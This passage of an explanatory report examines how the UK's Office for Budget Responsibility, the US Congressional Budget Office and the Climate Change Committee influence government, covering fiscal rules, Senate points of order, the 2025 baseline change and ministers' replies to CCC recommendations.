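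A government can meet the debt rule, which supplements the main mandate, without ever reducing debt. After an initial period, the rule requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the third year of the forecast, but each new forecast moves that year further into the future. Suppose a forecast shows debt at 94% of GDP in the first year, 96% in the second and 95% in the third. The government meets the rule because debt falls in the third year. Twelve months later, it has not made the promised savings, and the new forecast shows 96%, 98% and 97%. The government still meets the rule, even though debt has risen, because the forecast again shows a fall in the third year.

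The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* identifies this flaw and recommends a further commitment that, in normal times, debt should be lower in the third year than in the first. Both forecasts in the example would fail that test. A government could still meet it by promising savings it never makes, but it would have to promise much larger ones. The committee also wants substantially larger headroom to allow for unavoidable forecast errors, and a thorough consultation before anyone changes the rules again.

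### A budget without a forecast

All these arrangements depend on a forecast. On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth roughly £45 billion a year without one. This "mini-budget" was not formally a Budget, and the Charter required a forecast only for a Budget and on one other occasion each year. The Treasury's promise to explain disagreements with the OBR's forecast had no effect either, because there was no new forecast.

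Government borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to calm the market. Within a month Kwarteng had lost his job and his successor had reversed most of the tax cuts. It is hard to tell how much the missing forecast contributed, because investors had reason to dislike so much extra borrowing even with a forecast, and forced selling by pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse.

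The Labour government elected in 2024 closed the gap with a law it calls the fiscal lock. According to the explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* (2024), the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If the Treasury does not ask, and the OBR considers the measure significant, the OBR must inform the Treasury Committee and produce its own assessment as soon as reasonably practicable. The OBR decides when to publish, after consulting the chancellor.

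The Act leaves the definition of "fiscally significant" to the Charter, which sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast. In an economy of £3,500 billion, that is £35 billion. The OBR adds up all the measures announced since its last forecast, so a chancellor cannot avoid scrutiny by announcing two £20 billion tax cuts a month apart. It also counts costs and savings separately, because the savings might never arrive. A £40 billion tax cut therefore triggers the lock even if £40 billion of spending cuts pay for it.

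The lock does not apply to a measure that responds to an emergency and that the government intends to end within two years. A wage subsidy during a pandemic would probably qualify. The Treasury must say why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can produce a report anyway if it reasonably disagrees. The OBR has no such recourse under the Treasury's promise to explain why it has rejected a forecast.

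The lock would have applied to the mini-budget, which exceeded the threshold of 1% of GDP, then about £25 billion. The lock would not have stopped Kwarteng from announcing the mini-budget, and the OBR's assessment might have come after the market had reacted. The Treasury normally gives the OBR ten weeks' notice of a full forecast, and a new chancellor may not want to wait that long. The threshold is also so high that a permanent tax cut of £30 billion a year would fall below it, although the cut would cost twice Healey's headroom.

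### From two verdicts a year to one

The 2011 Act originally required the OBR to judge at least twice a year, once with each forecast, whether the government was meeting its fiscal mandate. In her November 2025 Budget, Reeves announced that the OBR would do this only once a year, at the Budget. The International Monetary Fund had recommended the change. The government argued that a second assessment each spring encouraged chancellors to change taxes and spending in response to small movements in a forecast, which made it harder for families and businesses to plan.

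On 13 January 2026 the Treasury Committee pointed out to Reeves, in its letter *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026), that both the Act and the Charter still required two assessments. HM Treasury replied nine days later that it would amend the Act. MPs debated the matching change to the Charter on 24 February. According to Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the opposition objected to deleting a paragraph that had required an assessment alongside every forecast.

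An opposition speaker also cited a different criticism from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which argued that the rules encourage governments to keep as little headroom as possible and then adjust policy to match a single, highly uncertain number. It proposed replacing the pass-or-fail test with a set of "fiscal traffic lights". With one verdict a year, chancellors make such adjustments less often, but they have the same incentive to keep little headroom.

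The OBR's March 2026 forecast contained no explicit judgement on the rules, according to the Institute for Government's *Spring forecast 2026* (2026). Section 254 of the Finance Act 2026 put the change into law, as the OBR records on its website. The practical loss is limited because the Charter still obliges the OBR to publish its forecast of the day-to-day budget, so anyone can compare that figure with the target and calculate the headroom. But the OBR no longer makes an official finding in the spring if the government is on course to break its rule. A chancellor who receives a bad forecast in March can now wait until the autumn to respond, when the outlook may be better or much worse.

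The episode also shows how much protection a statutory duty gives. The government needed an act to remove the second assessment, and MPs noticed when it seemed ready to drop the assessment without passing one. But a government with a majority passes a finance act every year, so it soon had a chance to change the law.

### The 50-year projections

The fiscal rules set targets for only the first few years of the OBR's projections. Its annual sustainability report, which looks 50 years ahead, has no target. When Tom Josephs and David Miles, two of the OBR's leaders, presented the latest one, they stressed that the long-run figures are not forecasts. *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) describes them as illustrations of the scale of the pressures and uses several scenarios to show the uncertainty. That uncertainty makes it difficult to base a fiscal rule on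 them. A small change in assumed productivity growth, compounded over 50 years, can change the result greatly, and a chancellor would have good reason to object to raising taxes on that basis.

The Lords committee complained in April that politicians pay too much attention to whether the government is meeting its short-term rules and too little to where debt is heading. To address this, the Treasury Committee asked the government in September 2026 to make time for a parliamentary debate on the sustainability report, and recommended an additional ten-year forecast. It rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence.

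The ten-year forecast is meant to help assess investments that pay off slowly. If a railway takes six years to build, a five-year forecast includes much of the cost and almost none of the extra economic activity. Under the current Charter, the OBR already has to analyse such effects beyond the forecast period where appropriate, but not in every forecast. Hughes and his predecessor Robert Chote, the OBR's first permanent chair, resisted calls for it to score policies over a longer period, warning that politicians could use the change to make their plans look better. The committee's version reduces that danger by keeping the ten-year figures out of the test of the fiscal rules. A chancellor could not use growth expected in year eight to show that a tax cut now meets the rules, but could still cite it in a speech.

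The request for a debate is more modest, and the Charter already requires both a debate and a vote when the government breaches its cap on welfare spending. The cap covers most welfare spending, and the OBR assesses it at the first Budget of each Parliament. If the OBR finds a breach, the work and pensions secretary must either propose measures to bring spending back under the cap or explain to the Commons why the breach is justified. MPs then debate and vote on the response, normally within 28 sitting days. For the sustainability report, the Treasury has a year to publish a reply, and the Charter does not require MPs to discuss the report or the reply.

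A debate would at least make a minister defend the reply in person, before MPs who could ask what it left out. The committee can only request a debate, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. By convention, departments answer select committee reports within two months, so the government's reply is due in late November 2026.

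## Why does the Congressional Budget Office carry weight when no one has to answer it?

Congress has written rules that attach consequences to the kind of cost estimate the CBO produces. If a bill's estimated cost exceeds limits that Congress set earlier, one senator can object, and the bill's supporters may then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to continue, even though they don't owe the CBO a reply. But Congress can change these rules, and in 2025 the Senate changed how it measured costs so that it could pass a $3.4 trillion tax and spending law.

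### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

In the early 1970s the president had a large budget staff and Congress had nothing comparable. Separate committees decided on taxes and on each area of spending, and Congress never voted on the total. President Richard Nixon complained, with some justice, that Congress could not control its own spending. He also refused to spend money that Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment. After Congress overrode his veto of a clean-water law in 1972, his administration released only half of the $18 billion the law provided over three years.

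Congress responded with the *Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, which Nixon signed four weeks before he resigned. The Act restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a Budget Committee, and introduced an annual budget resolution, in which Congress sets overall levels for spending and revenue without needing the president's signature. The CBO would supply the figures independently of the president.

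The rules on the CBO's director reflect that purpose, protecting the director from the president but hardly at all from Congress. Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)* describes a rival plan from 1974 that would have given the director a six-year term and required both chambers to approve the appointment. The final Act dropped the approval vote. Under the current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Establishment*, congressional leaders must choose a director without regard to party, and the present term ends on 3 January 2027. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution without giving a reason, though neither has ever removed one. The head of the OBR has more formal protection, because MPs can veto a dismissal.

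The CBO has a stronger right to information than the OBR. Federal agencies must supply any available material that the director considers necessary. Until 2024 they could withhold material if disclosing it would break another law. Congress removed that exception, on condition that the CBO keeps the material as confidential as the agency must. Congress also provided that no later law can narrow the right unless it refers to this provision by name.

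Early on, the CBO had to persuade people that it would act independently. Democrats controlled Congress when its leaders appointed the first CBO director, and Jimmy Carter, also a Democrat, then won the presidency. The CBO published what people took to be a very negative review of Carter's proposals. Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that this surprised members of Congress and convinced them that the office was serious about its independence.

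The CBO's refusal to recommend policies has helped it keep that reputation. When congressional leaders asked Elmendorf whether they could do something the CBO had costed, he would reply that of course they could: "That is up to you, not me." The CBO can still compare policies, which the OBR may not do. For example, the CBO publishes lists of options, such as raising the pension age, with an estimate of what each would save.

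### From committee vote to point of order

The process starts with the budget resolution, which sets limits for total spending and revenue and divides the spending among committees. If Congress fails to agree on a resolution, it can set substitute levels in a law.

When a committee approves a bill, the CBO must estimate its cost before the full House or Senate votes. Elmendorf said this duty, set by the founding Act, has been "roughly honoured", although Congress sometimes moves too fast for the CBO to finish. Most estimates attract little attention. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that a bill on trials of new disability benefit rules, which a House committee approved in June, would cost $8 million up to 2036.

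The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) designs its estimates around the rules they will be used to apply. One Senate rule forbids bills that would add more than $5 billion to certain deficits in any of the four decades after the ten-year budget period. Applying the rule requires a yes-or-no answer, so the CBO usually states whether a bill would exceed that limit, even though it is hardly realistic to predict a deficit in the 2050s to the nearest $5 billion.

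Even the ten-year figure can depend on guesses about what officials will do. *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) notes that broadly worded bills leave key decisions to agencies, which may carry out a policy differently than the CBO assumed. For tax bills, the CBO must use revenue estimates from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.

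The Budget Committees, not the CBO, decide whether a bill breaks a limit. The Senate Budget Committee describes its chairman as "the final arbiter of all numerical points of order". He normally relies on the CBO's figures, but he is a party politician and the law lets him use others.

Even a clear breach of a budget rule has no effect unless a member raises a point of order. *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2024) explains that a senator who supports the bill can then ask the Senate to waive the rule. Most waivers need the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the waiver. If the waiver fails and the presiding officer upholds the point of order, the bill usually goes back to committee. In the House, a simple majority can waive points of order in advance when it votes on the terms of debate,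 so the rules rarely stop a bill that House leaders want.

The 60-vote requirement is fragile because, for several of the most important rules, it is temporary. The Senate has had to renew it repeatedly since 1997 and once let it lapse, for about two weeks in 2002. When Saturno and Lynch wrote, the latest extension was due to end in September 2025.

The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* lists a rule that bars debate on a committee's bill until the CBO has published an estimate of the costs the bill would impose on state governments and businesses. This rule is the nearest Congress comes to a duty to hear the CBO before acting, but it is one of the easiest to set aside, because a waiver needs only 50 votes.

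### A bill that cost $196 billion

The Social Security Fairness Act (H.R. 82) is an example of a popular bill that came up against these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Fairness Act of 2023 (H.R. 82)* explains that the bill repealed two provisions that reduced benefits from Social Security, the US public pension system, for people who also had a pension from work outside that system. They included many retired teachers, police officers and firefighters.

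In September 2024 the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 82, Social Security Fairness Act of 2023* (2024) put the bill's cost at $195.65 billion up to 2034. The bill's supporters had bypassed the usual committee stage, so the CBO scored it as introduced. Despite its cost, the bill passed one budget test because the CBO answered "no" to whether it would increase long-term "on-budget" deficits. The law classes Social Security as off-budget. Opponents needed a different rule, which bars bills that increase Social Security's own deficit beyond the level set for budget enforcement.

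Senator Mike Lee of Utah invoked that rule on the night of 20 December 2024. According to the Congressional Record (2024), he said the bill exceeded the limit by $197.81 billion. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island moved to waive the objection. His motion needed 60 votes and passed by 66 to 30. The Senate then passed the bill by 76 votes to 20. If seven of the 66 had voted the other way, the bill would have gone back to committee two weeks before the end of that Congress, when all unfinished bills lapse.

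So a rule with a real consequence did not stop the bill, although the CBO's score gave opponents something to organise around. Senator Ted Cruz offered a version that he said would cost only $25 billion, but it lost by 64 votes to 32. News reports of the bill's passage, including Fortune's *Social Security benefits for many public service retirees get a boost* (2024), carried the CBO's figure. The same 96 senators took part in the waiver vote and the final vote, so at least ten of them voted to uphold the objection and then voted for the bill, which let them complain about the cost and still claim credit for the benefits.

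Ten years earlier, in February 2014, the same procedure had instead stopped a bill to expand veterans' benefits. Senator Jeff Sessions objected that the bill would exceed spending limits that the president had signed into law two months before. The vote to waive the limits was 56 to 41, four short of the 60 needed, so the votes of the three absent senators would not have been enough. Congressional Record (2014) shows the bill going back to committee.

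The budget rules were probably not necessary for that result, since 41 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate. The Congressional Record's *Comprehensive Veterans Health and Benefits and Military Retirement Pay Restoration Act* (2014) shows that some opponents also had reasons unrelated to cost. Senator Johnny Isakson, for example, preferred a rival bill that included sanctions on Iran. The budget objection gave opponents a respectable way to stop a bill for veterans, whom few senators would want to oppose directly.

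Budget rules make more difference to bills that opponents cannot block by prolonging debate. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate limits debate on certain budget bills and can pass them with a simple majority. These bills face extra restrictions, most of which take 60 votes to waive. Republicans used reconciliation for their 2017 health bills and their 2025 tax law.

### The health bills of 1994 and 2017

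President Bill Clinton's health plan would have required employers to help pay their workers' insurance premiums through regional purchasing bodies. The White House treated the premiums as private payments. In February 1994 the CBO concluded that they belonged in the federal budget, because the law would compel people to pay them. It also estimated that the plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the White House had promised to reduce them by almost $60 billion. Opponents used both findings against the plan, which died that September without a vote in either chamber.

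The CBO's report clearly hurt Clinton's health plan, especially because Democrats controlled Congress at the time. But public support had been falling since the previous autumn, insurers and small businesses were campaigning against the plan, and Democrats were divided between several alternatives. The plan failed even though the same report found that it would eventually reduce the country's total spending on health care. There was no floor vote, so it is impossible to say how many members the score influenced. The CBO may have had more effect earlier, when Clinton's advisers included limits on premium increases partly because they doubted that the CBO would credit the plan with large savings from competition alone.

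In 2017 Republicans wanted to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health law. In March the CBO estimated that the House bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years but leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. The savings helped the bill qualify for reconciliation. The budget rules did not take insurance coverage into account, but the coverage estimate dominated the debate and did more damage than any other CBO figure that year.

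House leaders withdrew the bill that month, then passed a revised version in May by 217 votes to 213, before the CBO had scored it. In June the CBO estimated that the Senate's version would leave 22 million more people uninsured. The same day, Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, cited the CBO's analysis in announcing that she would vote against taking up the bill. Senate leaders postponed the vote.

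In July, Senate leaders added amendments to the bill before the CBO had costed them, so nobody could show that the package met the rules for reconciliation. It therefore needed 60 votes, and got 43. It would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority, because nine Republicans opposed it. Three days later a much narrower repeal, which the CBO had costed, lost by 51 votes to 49.

Collins's statement is better evidence of influence than anything from 1994, and her vote mattered because the Republicans, with 52 senators, could lose only two. But the bills were also unpopular, state governors were lobbying against them, and some senators objected to the rushed process. The score probably made it harder for wavering senators to accept the assurance that nobody would lose out, even though the estimate was less certain than it looked. Part of the predicted loss of coverage came from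 ending the penalty for being uninsured, and in 2018 the CBO cut its estimate of that effect by about a third.

### How the Senate made $3.4 trillion disappear

A score measures how a bill would change the budget relative to a baseline, which is a projection of what would happen without the bill. The CBO's baseline normally follows current law, so it assumes that a tax cut due to expire will expire, and extending the tax cut counts as a cost. A "current policy" baseline assumes instead that the tax cut continues.

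Suppose a tax cut that costs $400 billion a year is about to expire. Measured against current law, making it permanent costs $4 trillion over ten years and $400 billion a year after that. Measured against current policy, it costs nothing because that baseline already includes the lost revenue, even though the Treasury borrows the same amount either way.

The choice mattered in 2025 because many of the tax cuts that Republicans had passed in 2017 were about to expire. Among other restrictions on reconciliation, the Senate's Byrd rule forbids provisions that add to deficits beyond the budget period, usually ten years. Republicans had complied in 2017 by making most of the cuts for individuals temporary, which also kept the official cost down. In 2025 they wanted to make the cuts permanent, which would have broken the rule if the Senate had measured the cost against current law.

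Lindsey Graham, chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, claimed the power to choose the baseline for the calculation under the provision that lets his committee determine the figures, and he chose current policy. Democrats challenged him, and on 30 June the Senate let his choice stand by 53 votes to 47. Republicans needed only a majority to change the baseline, whereas openly setting aside the Byrd rule would have taken 60 votes.

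The CBO estimated that the final bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years measured against current law, but reduce them by several hundred billion dollars on Graham's basis.

Graham's side had a serious argument, because the CBO's normal baseline already assumes that some large benefit programmes will continue after their legal authority runs out. Treating tax cuts differently looks biased towards spending, and most families would see the end of a tax cut as a tax rise. But under Graham's method, a Congress could pass a temporary tax cut, record only the temporary cost, and then extend it for ever at no recorded cost, which is more or less what happened between 2017 and 2025. In the December 2024 debate on H.R. 82, Democratic senator Ron Wyden had accused Republicans of planning to use "every budget gimmick under the Sun" for their tax bill.

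The White House also disputed the CBO's view of the economic effects. The CBO expected the law to raise growth very slightly, while the administration predicted a huge effect. Elmendorf told MPs that at least three outside organisations had produced estimates close to the CBO's, and that the administration had damaged its credibility with the claim and persuaded few people. The bill still passed the Senate, with the vice-president breaking a 50–50 tie.

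The CBO therefore kept its credibility, but its estimates lost their procedural consequence. Enforcing the Byrd rule would probably not have stopped Republican leaders, who were determined to extend the tax cuts and could have made them temporary again, but it would have forced a later Congress to vote on them. British chancellors who are about to miss a fiscal target can replace it, whereas the Senate kept its limit and changed how it measured compliance.

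### What Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee

Many of the differences between the CBO and the OBR follow from whom they serve. The CBO serves a legislature separate from the executive, Elmendorf said, whereas the OBR works inside the government's own budget process.

| | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|
| Status of its forecast | One of two: the president's budget office makes its own | The government's official forecast |
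| Whose proposals it costs | Those of both parties in Congress | The government's |
| When it costs a bill | After a committee approves it | When it judges the policy firm enough |
| Usual forecast period | Ten years | Five years |
| Forecast before new policies | Published separately | Not published before the Budget |

The timing rule protects the CBO from accusations of favouritism because the CBO does not have to decide which bills deserve a score. Dame Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the OBR had scored the government's planning bill but not its employment rights bill, although both were still going through Parliament. The CBO also works from a bill's exact wording, so it has to make fewer assumptions. Elmendorf thought the OBR should not cost election promises, partly because they rarely spell out the details.

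He was cautious about giving a forecast too much force. The US once had numerical deficit targets, he said, but the system broke down because of unexpected events and the difficulty of forecasting, and the CBO came under particular scrutiny then. A target for the whole deficit is more vulnerable to forecasting errors than a test of one bill. Weak growth can push the deficit past its target, just as it can wipe out a chancellor's headroom, but the estimated cost of a bill to build schools may hardly change. For a rule like the UK's, he suggested more headroom or a margin of error around the limit.

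Elmendorf's evidence on long-range work is the most useful for anyone deciding whether to copy the CBO. The CBO publishes 30-year projections every year, but they do not always get attention. They show debt on a path that successive directors have called unsustainable, yet Congress does not have to vote on them. John Grady, a Labour MP, asked whether the UK government should have to publish a detailed response to the OBR's long-run report, followed by a debate in Parliament. Elmendorf saw "a virtue" in some official reaction, and thought such a mechanism might encourage American politicians to face the problem too.

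A cost estimate doesn't need a reply because it gives Congress one number to compare with a limit when a bill is already heading for a vote. A 30-year projection gives a range of possible futures and isn't tied to a bill that Congress could block. Most assessments of advanced AI would have the same problem. A body could publish a model's time horizon, but lawmakers could raise a point of order only if they had agreed on a maximum and were considering a bill that would push the time horizon past it.

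## Do governments act on what these bodies tell them?

British governments have set every carbon budget at or close to the level the CCC recommended, but between 2009 and 2020 they accepted fewer than a quarter of the detailed policies recommended in its progress reports. The evidence on fiscal councils mostly concerns forecasts. Governments with a fiscal council tend to make less optimistic forecasts, but it is hard to prove that the council is the reason.

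### How ministers answered 592 recommendations

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It classifies the government's replies to the 700 recommendations the CCC made in its progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The government answered 592 and accepted 23% of those.

Ministers replied to every recommendation they had to. *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023), a doctoral thesis that uses the same data, explains why the other 108 got no separate reply. Fifty-five were recommendations on adaptation from before 2015, when the government began replying on that subject. The remaining 53 were word-for-word repeats in the 2020 report, where the CCC had addressed the same recommendation to several departments, and the government answered each only the first time it appeared.

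Dudley sorted the replies into five categories, using a scheme other researchers had devised to study ministers' responses to parliamentary committees. Full acceptance requires explicit agreement and a commitment to act. Partial acceptance means agreeing with the general idea but not the details, or accepting one part and ignoring the rest. A non-committal reply might promise to consider the matter, or accept one part and refuse another. Partial rejection includes replies that call the action unnecessary, or that avoid the point by describing policies that do something else.

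In 2019, for example, the CCC asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects were delayed or cancelled. The government replied with a page about its existing schemes for financing power stations and about progress on the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Dudley counted this as a partial rejection.

| Reply | Mitigation (cutting emissions), 2009–2020 | Adaptation, 2015–2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
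| Accepted in full | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Partly accepted | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 |
| Partly rejected | 209 | 48 | 257 |
| Rejected in full | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 484 | 108 | 592 |

Ministers accepted 22% of the recommendations on mitigation, rejected 47%, and gave a non-committal reply to just under a third. On adaptation, they accepted 27%, rejected 49%, and gave a non-committal reply to just under a quarter.

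Only 34 of the 592 replies (6%) were an unqualified yes or no. The law can require a minister to reply, but most replies allowed the government to claim later that it had neither agreed nor refused.

Published summaries of the research differ on how often recommendations were accepted in full. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from a climate research centre, says that 2% of the accepted recommendations were accepted in full. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* seems to mean 2% of all recommendations. The counts in the thesis support the second reading, because the 12 full acceptances are 2% of the 592 replies but 9% of the 134 acceptances.

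The UK government has described its own record far more favourably. In 2023 it claimed to be acting on 85% of the CCC's priority recommendations. In its reply to the 2025 progress report, it said it was acting on all ten of that year's priority actions, the first of which was to make electricity cheaper.

These claims do not strictly contradict Dudley's figures. They cover later years and only the recommendations that the CCC considered most important, and "acting on" a recommendation is a looser test than accepting it. If the CCC asks for a new regulation and the government points to a consultation on the same subject, it can say it is acting, while Dudley would probably record a partial rejection or a non-committal reply. Her stricter scheme also involves judgement, because some replies ran to several pages and she classified each by what she considered its predominant message. Another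 reader might have moved a fair number of replies by one category, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 23% and 85%.

### Which recommendations ministers accepted

Ministers accepted a much smaller share of the CCC's mitigation recommendations after its first few years. They accepted 29 of the 67 it made from 2009 to 2011, or 43%, but only 76 of the next 417, or 18%. In 2019 they accepted one out of 48, and only in part. A founding member of the CCC told Dudley that there had been a "honeymoon period" when the government had just passed the Climate Change Act and did not want to be seen refusing the committee's advice. The CCC also moved from electricity generation to buildings and industry, where its recommendations affected people's homes and jobs.

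Dudley and her co-authors also used logistic regression to test whether the features of a recommendation predicted the reply. This method estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one feature while the others stay the same.

Among mitigation recommendations, the odds of acceptance were 4.4 times as high for those that covered several sectors of the economy. Dudley and colleagues describe these as over four times "more likely" to be accepted, but that treats odds as probabilities. If a single-sector recommendation has a 20% chance of acceptance, its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.4 gives odds of 1.1, or a chance of about 52%, so a cross-sector recommendation would be about two and a half times as likely to be accepted. Including a target, such as a quantity or a delivery date, would likewise lower a 20% chance to about 9%.

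For adaptation recommendations, the odds of acceptance were about 4.5 times higher if the CCC had made the recommendation before. No other feature predicted acceptance.

The finding on repetition is the least secure of the three. It rests on only 29 acceptances, and repetition made no significant difference in the much larger set of mitigation recommendations. The researchers also estimated more than 120 relationships across their six models. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would appear statistically significant by chance even if no feature mattered. The results for cross-sector scope and targets were strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

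However, officials gave Dudley plausible reasons why repeating a recommendation might work. By the following year, the evidence may have improved, a more sympathetic minister may have taken office, and civil servants have had longer to think. Some remembered advising their minister to accept a repeated recommendation because the problem was "not going away".

Their explanation of the other two findings is less encouraging. Cross-sector recommendations were easier to accept because they tended to be vaguer and left the government more freedom. Recommendations with targets were safer to reject, because targets made it easier for outsiders to see whether the government had kept its word. An advisory body could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making vaguer recommendations with fewer targets.

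CAST advises such bodies to make recommendations short, clear and direct, and the Tyndall Centre links acceptance to naming an addressee and keeping to a single action. The regressions in the thesis give little support to that link, since neither naming a department in a mitigation recommendation nor keeping to one action made acceptance significantly more likely. The advice may still be good, because a clear recommendation makes a refusal harder to disguise, but a body that follows it should not expect the government to accept more of its recommendations.

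Rejections depended more on which department received the recommendation. The odds that ministers would reject a mitigation recommendation were twice as high when the CCC addressed it to a department that did not sponsor the committee. One former insider said the CCC struggled even to get meetings with the department responsible for housing, which was close to the developers who would have to pay for better buildings.

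Every reply also went through an internal clearance process in which any department could object to a change of policy. The Treasury, which settles most spending in multi-year rounds, could object to anything that cost money between rounds. Officials said clearance took so much of the time allowed that policy teams often had only three or four weeks to consider the recommendations. One official called the reply a "mechanistic process" that recorded what ministers had already decided.

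### Why carbon budgets fare better

By contrast, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan concluded in 2018 that governments had generally followed the CCC's advice on the level of carbon budgets, "albeit not always to the letter". They had reviewed the five budgets that Parliament had set by then. For the fifth, the CCC proposed 1,765 million tonnes including international shipping, but ministers left shipping out and legislated 1,725 million. Fankhauser is a former member of the CCC, as the report discloses, but nobody seriously disputes this finding.

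Ministers have since accepted the recommended levels for the sixth and seventh budgets too, although MPs had questioned the CCC's reasoning on the seventh. In February 2026 the CCC's chair, Nigel Topping, wrote to the Environmental Audit Committee to defend the advice. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair of the Climate Change Committee, Nigel Topping CMG* (2026), he addressed doubts about whether the technology was ready, how much people would have to change their behaviour and what it would cost.

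One explanation is that the law makes advice on carbon budgets harder to reject. A minister who sets a different budget from the one recommended has to publish reasons and get the number through Parliament, but can turn down a recommendation in a progress report in a paragraph that few people will read. Another is that a distant carbon budget requires less of the ministers who agree to it. An official who had dealt with both kinds of advice told Dudley that "setting the overall target [was] a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies".

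We cannot tell from the record how much each explanation contributes, because governments have always had to give reasons for changing a carbon budget but never for refusing a specific policy. There are also only seven budgets to compare with hundreds of recommendations. But Dudley's interviews suggest that the ease of agreeing to a distant total matters a great deal. Officials objected to recommendations because they would cost money, annoy voters and require legislation, and a stricter duty to give reasons would not remove these objections.

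The results on adaptation also suggest that the strength of the law has little effect on how often ministers say in writing that they accept advice. Several interviewees felt that the CCC's adaptation advice had "no teeth" because the Act sets no targets for adaptation. Yet ministers accepted a slightly larger share of it than of the mitigation advice, which had much stronger legal backing.

### A yes that changes nothing, and a no that does

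Governments can accept advice without following it, so written acceptances are easy to count but don't show whether a government acted. In 2015 the CCC's adaptation committee recommended that the next national adaptation programme should set clear priorities, and the government accepted this in full. The committee repeated the recommendation in 2017, and the government again accepted it in full, noting that the committee had made it before. The law already required ministers to produce a programme, so they gave up nothing by agreeing that it should have priorities.

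Even when the government acts on advice from the Climate Change Committee (CCC), it may later weaken its policies. It agreed to bring forward its ban on new petrol and diesel cars and to increase the use of heat pumps, then relaxed both policies in 2023 against the CCC's advice. In November 2026 the CCC was warning ministers against weakening the mandate that requires carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles.

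Governments also sometimes adopt a recommendation years after failing to commit to it. The CCC recommended action on overheating in buildings at least ten times between 2011 and 2020, and never got more than a non-committal reply. In 2021, after several heatwaves had caused deaths and attracted press coverage, the government published a strategy that included a plan to deal with overheating. One official attributed the change to the deaths, lost productivity and media attention. Baroness Brown, who chaired the CCC's adaptation committee, thought the weather had reinforced its recommendation. Dudley's count records the advice as a failure because it covers only official replies up to 2020.

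None of this shows what would have happened without the CCC, so it can't tell us how much influence the CCC had. For example, the CCC recommended reforming the electricity market in October 2009, the government accepted three months later, and Parliament passed the main legislation in 2013. Averchenkova and colleagues call the CCC "instrumental" in the reform. But an official told Dudley that it would be an "overreach" to call the CCC instrumental in the design, and another said the government would have reformed the market anyway, because the energy regulator and the company running the national grid also wanted it. Ministers also had to meet a European target for renewable energy. A former CCC official called the CCC one influence among several.

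Governments can also influence the advice they receive. CCC staff met officials before publishing a report, learned what the government might accept and sometimes reworded a recommendation to meet objections. Occasionally officials and the CCC discussed whether a recommendation would help to unblock a policy that part of the government already wanted. One minister told the CCC's chair that it was useful to be able to tell the Treasury that the statutory adviser had demanded something. The government may well accept such a recommendation, but the CCC's influence then comes from strengthening one side of an internal argument rather than from introducing the idea.

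Some people Dudley interviewed thought the CCC's main effect was slower still. In their view, its analysis reached businesses, campaigners and journalists, whose opinions then changed what ministers thought they could get away with. This is plausible, and the overheating case fits it, but the evidence is largely insiders' memories of events up to 14 years earlier. CCC staff have a reason to think their work mattered, and officials may prefer to think that ministers made up their own minds.

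### What MPs and peers do with the advice

Parliamentary debates leave a better record of this wider influence. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the CCC in UK parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the CCC's analysis, and the committee's influence grew over the decade. Most politicians who cited the committee supported it, and they typically cited it to hold the government to account or to argue for a more ambitious policy.

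The same researchers' 2018 report found that members mentioned the CCC in debates on 21 government bills. These were most often the four energy bills of the period, but also included bills on water, housing, infrastructure and civil aviation. The CCC had no duty to advise on most of these bills. Opposition politicians cited it particularly often, as one would expect, because its reports list the government's shortcomings and citing them saves an opposition MP from having to prove that the criticism is fair.

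A mention of the CCC in debate does not show that its advice changed policy. An MP who already wants more money for flood defences will cite whichever respected body agrees, and might have made the same speech without it. The researchers could not rule this out, because there was no comparable Parliament without a CCC. They also looked for cases where a government cited experts merely to justify what it had already decided, and found little evidence of this.

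They also found little sign that the CCC's analysis had become politicised, but their data stop in 2018. The three largest parties supported the Climate Change Act throughout that decade, whereas the Conservatives now want to repeal it. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, extend the work to 2025, using more than 1,700 contributions to parliamentary proceedings. They examine how Brexit, the pandemic, the rising cost of living and growing polarisation affected the CCC's role. The years after 2018 are a harder test, because once parties disagree about climate policy, they may attack a body they all used to quote approvingly.

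### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

Researchers can test fiscal councils more rigorously, because dozens of countries publish forecasts that can later be checked against outcomes. They usually subtract the actual figure for growth or the budget balance from the government's forecast, then test whether the average error is smaller in countries with an independent council.

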